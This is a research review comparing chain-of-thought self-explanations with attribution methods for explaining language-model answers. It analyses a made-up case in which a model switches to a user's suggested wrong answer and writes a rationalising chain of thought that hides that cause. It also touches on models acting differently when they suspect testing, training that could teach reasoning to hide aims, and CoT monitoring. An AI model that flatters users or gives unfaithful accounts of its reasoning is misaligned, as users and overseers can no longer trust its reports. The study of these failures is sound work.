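Whether this counts as privileged access depends on the definition. Li and colleagues require only that a model trained to explain itself be more accurate than other models trained to explain it, so an internal rerun would qualify. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) requires access to internal variables and intermediate computations that an outsider could not reliably recover from the model's behaviour, and a rerun would not establish that access.

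When a user asks whether a suggestion in the prompt changed the answer, a model that correctly reruns the question without the suggestion will give a correct report, so how it arrives at the report hardly matters. This matters more when no edit can check the report, such as when a developer asks whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but did not write this down. A model that has learned to predict the effect of deleting a sentence may have learned nothing that helps it answer that question.

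## Both kinds of explanation judged by theories of explanation

A model's explanation may correctly identify which sentence changed its answer, but the user may still not know why the sentence had that effect. Philosophers and psychologists have studied what people expect of an explanation beyond accuracy. By their criteria, CoT and attribution have different failings, which are easiest to see when both explain the same answer.

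Suppose a user asks a model which planet has more known moons, Saturn (option A) or Jupiter (option B), and it correctly answers A. In a new conversation the user adds "I think it's B", and the model answers B after this CoT:

> Jupiter is the largest planet and has the strongest gravity, so it can hold more moons than Saturn. Galileo saw four of them as early as 1610. The answer is B.

For the attribution, an experimenter deletes the question, the user's remark or both, always leaves the two options in place, and lets the model write a new CoT each time. (The case and its numbers are made up.)

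| Text that accompanies the options | Share of runs that end in B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| The question | 0.2 |
| The remark | 0.9 |
| The question and the remark | 0.8 |

The remark raises the share by 0.4 without the question and by 0.6 with it, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The question's value is −0.2, and the two add up to the difference of 0.3 between the first and last rows. These conditions favour attribution, because the cause is a single phrase and the experimenter ran the model many times. If the experimenter had held the CoT fixed, its argument for Jupiter would probably have received most of the attribution.

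### What people want to hear

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) draws on a survey of more than 250 publications from the social sciences and philosophy. He argues that researchers in explainable AI mostly rely on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is, and highlights four findings they tend to overlook.

Explanations are contrastive. People ask why something happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

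Explanations are also selective, since people pick one or two causes from a possibly endless number. They refer to causes, and few people are satisfied with a statistical generalisation that doesn't include one. Finally, they are social, in that the explainer fits the explanation to what the listener seems to believe, and the listener can question it. Miller therefore distinguishes finding causes from explaining. A system that displays a chain of causes leaves users to work out the explanation themselves, which he thinks most lay users cannot do.

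These findings describe which explanations people accept, and people can accept false ones. Miller allows that a system designed to win trust might sometimes do better with a less likely explanation that convinces people. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, that would sacrifice faithfulness for plausibility.

### What makes an explanation likely to be true

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, take criteria from the philosophy of science that are meant to indicate truth. They count an explanation in mechanistic interpretability as valid only if it is about the model itself, refers to real things inside it, makes testable predictions, and gives an unbroken causal chain from start to finish. They call this last property causal-mechanistic.

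A valid explanation can still be a bad one. A complete record of every operation in the network is accurate and testable, but it compresses nothing, so nobody learns much from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want explanations to be simple, fruitful (they predict new observations) and hard to vary. They take the last virtue from the physicist David Deutsch and illustrate it with a Greek myth in which winter comes because Demeter is sad while her daughter visits Hades. The myth's prediction that winter comes everywhere at once is testable and false. The myth is also easy to vary, because another god could replace Demeter without changing any prediction.

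Interpretability research adds the criteria of faithfulness, robustness to irrelevant changes, and usefulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate neither CoT nor feature attribution, but their definitions can be applied to the planets case along with the other criteria.

| Criterion | The CoT | The attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Contrasts the planets, not the conversations | Yes |
| Selective | Yes, but omits the decisive cause | Only if someone groups or trims the scores |
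| Causal | Gives reasons that did not decide the answer | Names the cause without a reason |
| Social | Yes, perhaps too much | No |
| Falsifiable | Easily as a claim about planets, less so about the model | Yes |
| Simple | Yes | Yes here, rarely with long prompts |
| Hard to vary | No | Yes |
| Causal-mechanistic | No | No |
| Faithful | No | Yes, about this cause |
| Robust | The answer survives rewording, but self-reports may not | Depends on the method's settings |
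| Useful | For checking the answer | For checking the remark's influence |

### Reasons and causes

If the user asks why the model chose Jupiter rather than Saturn, the CoT at least compares the two. If the user asks why it chose B now and A before, the CoT doesn't explain the change, because Jupiter's gravity was the same in both conversations. Its reasons fit the foil as well as the fact, as in the example of Elizabeth being hot. Miller cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's view that a sensible contrast needs a fact and a foil with largely the same history, so that the difference stands out. The two conversations differ only in the remark, and attribution identifies it. Planted-hint experiments and the paired questions of Arcuschin and colleagues also have this structure.

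The attribution would be less reliable if the foil were, for example, a more hesitant remark, because the impossibility theorems show that an output's response to smaller changes can't always be inferred from a score.

Miller also reports the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two meanings of "why". The word can ask for a cause, such as the physics that makes planets round, or for a purpose, such as the one designers had in making ball bearings round. Attribution gives the first kind of explanation by showing that the remark made B more common. The CoT offers the second, a set of reasons for choosing B. A user may well want both. The score of 0.5 does not show whether the model treated the remark as evidence, picked the answer likely to please the user or simply copied the letter.

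The CoT is brief and selective, but selects the wrong things. The attribution is equally brief only because the experimenter divided the prompt into two pieces. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) found that people who highlighted the parts of a passage that explained an answer marked about 15 words on average. Two gradient-based methods spread their scores across the passage and overlapped by less than a quarter with the words people had marked.

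A CoT is in ordinary language, and the user can ask the model about it. But fitting the explanation to the listener may have contributed to the problem here, since a user who believed in B received an argument for B. Attribution scores, by contrast, are the same for every reader. Turning them into fluent prose is not an easy fix, because such sentences barely helped the observers in Hong and Roth's experiment.

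### Testing and varying the explanations

Anyone can test the attribution by deleting the remark and counting how often the model still answers B. The CoT is also testable as a claim about planets, and looking up the number of moons refutes it. To test it as a claim about the model, the reader has to derive a prediction from it, for example that the model will also choose Jupiter without the remark. This CoT would fail such a test, although Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations often pass.

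Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a formula for how hard an explanation E is to vary:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if E is true, and k(E) is the complexity of E. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of this score, so that small edits lower the score.

Suppose the model answers B in four of five runs with the remark and in one of five runs without it. If the remark raises the probability of B from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability of these ten answers is 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. If only the facts about the planets matter, the probability of B must be the same with and without the remark. A value of 0.5 fits the answers best and gives them a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The explanation that includes the remark therefore fits better by 2.8 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With a hundred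 runs in the same proportions, the difference would be 28 bits, and with enough runs it would exceed any fixed penalty for the added complexity.

These predictions would fail if we replaced "the user's remark" with "the order of the options". But the CoT could say "greatest mass" instead of "strongest gravity" without changing the predictions, just as the myth could use another god instead of Demeter. Models can often write such arguments for whichever answer they have reached, as Claude did when a hint pointed to fish.

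Neither explanation is causal-mechanistic. The attribution links the prompt to the answer without describing the steps between them. The CoT has steps, but they may not be the ones the model used, since it can probably recall which planet has more moons without writing anything. An attribution graph comes closer to a causal-mechanistic explanation, as in Claude's cosine problem. On tasks that a model can't do without writing, the CoT is part of the mechanism.

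The attribution's good marks for faithfulness also depend on the method, since integrated gradients missed many of the shortcut tokens that Bastings and colleagues planted for BERT. The CoT's bad marks apply only to this particular text. If it had read "The user thinks it's B, so I will go along with that", it would have met nearly every criterion in the table and given a reason that the attribution lacks. Hase and Potts trained models to write CoTs of this kind.

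### Rewording the explanation and rewording the situation

A robust explanation should not depend on wording that makes no difference. Yeo, Satapathy and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable are Reasoning Explanations from Prompting Large Language Models?*, tested this together with faithfulness and usefulness. They had Llama 2 70B answer common-sense questions with five prompting methods, and applied four tests:

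- Another model reworded the CoT, and they counted how often the answer changed.
- It inserted mistakes into the CoT, and they again counted changed answers.
- They edited the question so that a different answer became correct, and checked whether the new CoT mentioned the edit.
- They trained a small model with the CoTs and measured how much its accuracy improved, with a correction for CoTs that give the answer away.

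Yeo and colleagues also proposed SEA-CoT, which generates ten CoTs and keeps those that reach the most common answer. It then selects the one that best fits the question and answer, based on shared words and on whether the model classifies the texts as agreeing. The table compares ways of choosing among the CoTs on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps to answer.

| Choice of CoT | Answers changed by rewording | Edits not mentioned | Answers changed by mistakes | Small model's gain |
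|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.1% | 6.4% | 62.2% | 11.9 |
| Most probable | 1.8% | 6.6% | 61.8% | 12.6 |
| Most shared words | 1.6% | 5.0% | 70.8% | 14.9 |
| SEA-CoT | 1.2% | 3.8% | 61.2% | 17.0 |

Llama's answers clearly depended on the meaning of the CoT much more than on its wording. But the argument for Jupiter would pass the same tests, even though it leaves out the remark. Rewording the argument would still lead to B, and inserting a claim that Saturn has stronger gravity might well lead to A.

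The scores for mentioning edits are also easy to misread, because some of SEA-CoT's improvement probably comes from how it selects CoTs. It chooses those that repeat words from the question, and the test checks for words from the edited part of the question. In the planets case, such a method might favour a CoT that repeats the user's remark, whether or not the remark had influenced the answer.

The criteria can also conflict. With SEA-CoT, the 70-billion-parameter model did better than the 7- and 13-billion versions on every test except the one that inserts mistakes into the reasoning. There it changed 61% of its answers, compared with about 70% for the smaller models. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's accuracy. If so, a model scores worse on this test for recovering from an error. Jia and Mu tried to resolve the same difficulty by sorting the continuations.

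Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, changed the wording of a situation and had models produce their own self-explanations. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission. With each action, they had to rate their strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One tool was described as resetting the model's "internal processing state" but did nothing to help with the task. After the models used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of 200 runs succeeded. A tool described as only checking the system's status had a smaller effect on all four models' ratings.

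This does not prove that the ratings were false. The task stayed the same, but Szeider leaves open whether the tool's description changed the models' internal state, as a sugar pill can change how much pain a patient feels. The basic prompt also asked about the model's own state, not its progress. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell when Szeider told the models to base them only on task outcomes and to ignore the tool's language, which is a more damaging result. (Claude stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a reliable comparison.) Ratings of strain are not CoTs, so the experiment has little bearing on the argument for Jupiter. But it shows that a self-report can change with a description that is irrelevant to what the report is supposed to cover.

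These studies include no comparable test of attribution, but attribution scores also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In the "not bad" example, LIME's scores changed when LIME's weights were changed.

### Usefulness to people

Pafla and colleagues tested whether either kind of explanation helps people judge an answer. In their study, 136 participants read short Wikipedia passages, each with a question and an answer, and decided whether the answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw highlights from integrated gradients, from conservative LRP (another gradient-based method), or from people. Others saw text written by people or by ChatGPT. All were told that the answers and explanations came from an AI.

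The participants with highlights and those with text had different questions, so the table should be read within each half.

| Explanation | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| **Questions with highlights** | |
| None | 79.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 80.8% |
| Conservative LRP | 72.5% |
| Human highlights | 71.9% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 71.7% |
| **Questions with text** | |
| None | 72.5% |
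| Human explanation | 76.7% |
| ChatGPT explanation | 67.5% |
| Quotation or paraphrase of the passage | 67.5% |

None of the differences within either half was statistically significant. With about 15 people per condition, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, as Pafla and colleagues acknowledge. Whether the AI was right mattered far more, with participants accepting 95% of its correct answers but catching only 52% of its wrong ones.

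People's opinions of the explanations did not reliably show how much the explanations helped them. They rated human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than integrated gradients on a five-point scale, yet performed no better with them. Participants who trusted the AI more also judged its answers less accurately, with a correlation of −0.38. Some of this follows from the study's design, because the AI was wrong half the time and anyone who trusted it would make many mistakes. Pafla and colleagues suspect that people like a heat map when it marks the words they would have marked themselves, and call this explanation confirmation bias.

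In the ChatGPT condition, ChatGPT explained answers from an older model, BERT, so the condition does not test self-explanation. The prompt told ChatGPT to explain why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Like the planets case, though, the condition gives the user a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

The study also complicates Miller's account. When 40 other people explained their own answers in writing, 60 of the 82 explanations just quoted or paraphrased the passage, and only six clarified a confusing point or contrasted the answer with a wrong one. When the answer to a question is in the text, pointing to the right line may be enough of an explanation.

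### Can a self-explanation be grounded in the model?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, would object to judging the two kinds side by side. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again and predicts a likely continuation. An explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, parameters or activations behind the answer. Sarkar argues that the model has no access to these, so what it writes cannot reflect them. He calls the result an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe. He contrasts it with LIME and SHAP, which he considers grounded in the model. In his view, asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt makes no difference.

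The argument is weakest for CoT, because the answer can depend on the steps when the model writes them first, as it did in Lanham and colleagues' mistakes test. Such a step is part of the process that produces the answer, so it does not need to be a retrospective account of a hidden process.

The premise about access is also too strong for explanations that come after the answer. When a Transformer continues a conversation, it still uses the internal representations it computed for the earlier text, including some that helped produce the answer, so an explanation could reflect them. Experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Eftekharizadeh gave different results on whether it does.

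LIME and SHAP are less grounded in the model's mechanism than Sarkar suggests, because they cannot distinguish between models that reach the same outputs in different ways. Their advantage over self-explanations is that they run the model on changed inputs.

Sarkar's practical warning still holds despite these replies. He cites the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given them were real, and it said they were. That confirmation was no better supported than its original answer. Sarkar also thinks self-explanations can be useful as arguments to think about. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula usually wants to know how the formula works, and explaining how the language model works would only distract them.

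### What an unfaithful chain of thought still permits

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that CoT is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The paper, which revises the one Zaman and Srivastava replied to, sets four conditions for a faithful CoT. Its steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would affect the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning. The CoT must disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation. The reasoning must also be sound.

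They also measured how much research relies on CoT meeting such conditions. GPT-4o classified extracts from 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the CoT being a true account of the model's computation. This was the case for 14 of the 35 medical papers and 3 of the 13 law and finance papers.

Barez and colleagues do not want people to stop using CoT. They distinguish three failures by what a reader can still conclude.

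| Failure | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The CoT rationalises an answer that has another cause | The argument for Jupiter | The CoT is actively misleading about the process |
| The model corrects an error without saying so | It writes that a side is 16 cm long, then calculates with the right length, 13 | The answer is right, but the stated route may not be |
| The model uses a hidden shortcut | It recalls an answer while writing out a derivation | The CoT is useful if someone validates it |

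This is more helpful than a single verdict of "unfaithful" because it separates what a reader can learn about the problem from what they can learn about the model. But the last category is too lenient. Barez and colleagues describe its CoTs as "lossy, not false", yet they include in it Claude's claim to have carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59. That claim was false, and it came from a post-hoc explanation rather than a CoT.

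Two of the four conditions are also questionable. Soundness does not belong in a definition of faithfulness, because a faithful account of bad reasoning has to contain the bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, yet go on to call the four conditions jointly necessary. Their test of causal relevance can fail because, as they discuss, models often have several routes to an answer. If changing a step blocks one route, another can take over, so a step that helped produce the answer may seem irrelevant. Occlusion misses redundant words for the same reason.

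The planted-hint experiments give good support to the claim that CoT is not sufficient. The claim that it is not necessary holds for models in general, since researchers can study a model that writes no CoT, but not for every answer. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, an explanation that leaves them out omits part of the cause.

The best case for CoT is therefore more modest than the position Barez and colleagues attack. Korbak and colleagues want to monitor CoTs for signs of misbehaviour, which requires only that some evidence of it appears in the text. Barez and colleagues accept this use.

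### People's reports of their own reasons

People also give wrong reasons for their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

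Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the process behind a judgement and explain it by what seems a plausible cause, based on theories they share with others. In several experiments, outsiders who knew only the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. Such explanations can still be correct when the real cause is also plausible.

Studies of language models found a similar pattern. Models named words that any reader would have named, and a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behavior only slightly more than another model's explanations did. The shoppers' reasons are most like post-hoc explanations, because the shoppers gave them after choosing. A CoT is more like thinking aloud, which can influence the choice. But the argument for Jupiter shows that a person or a model could think aloud without mentioning what prompted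 the thought.

Barez and colleagues give three reasons to hold models to a higher standard of faithfulness than people, even if people's explanations are no better than CoTs. First, people's accounts in important matters can be checked against documents and other evidence, while developers often use CoT without such checks. Second, training can teach a model to write reasoning that hides its aims, which they say does not normally happen to people. Third, researchers are allowed to inspect a model's activations, whereas law and morality limit how far anyone may inspect a person's thoughts.

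The second reason is doubtful, since most people learn early to give acceptable reasons instead of real ones. The third depends on methods that still explain the model's behavior on only a minority of the prompts researchers try. A stronger reason is that a model is much easier to test than a person. Nisbett and Wilson could detect the effect of position only across many shoppers, and could not tell any one shopper whether position had decided her choice. With a model, an experimenter can remove the user's remark and ask the same question a hundred times.
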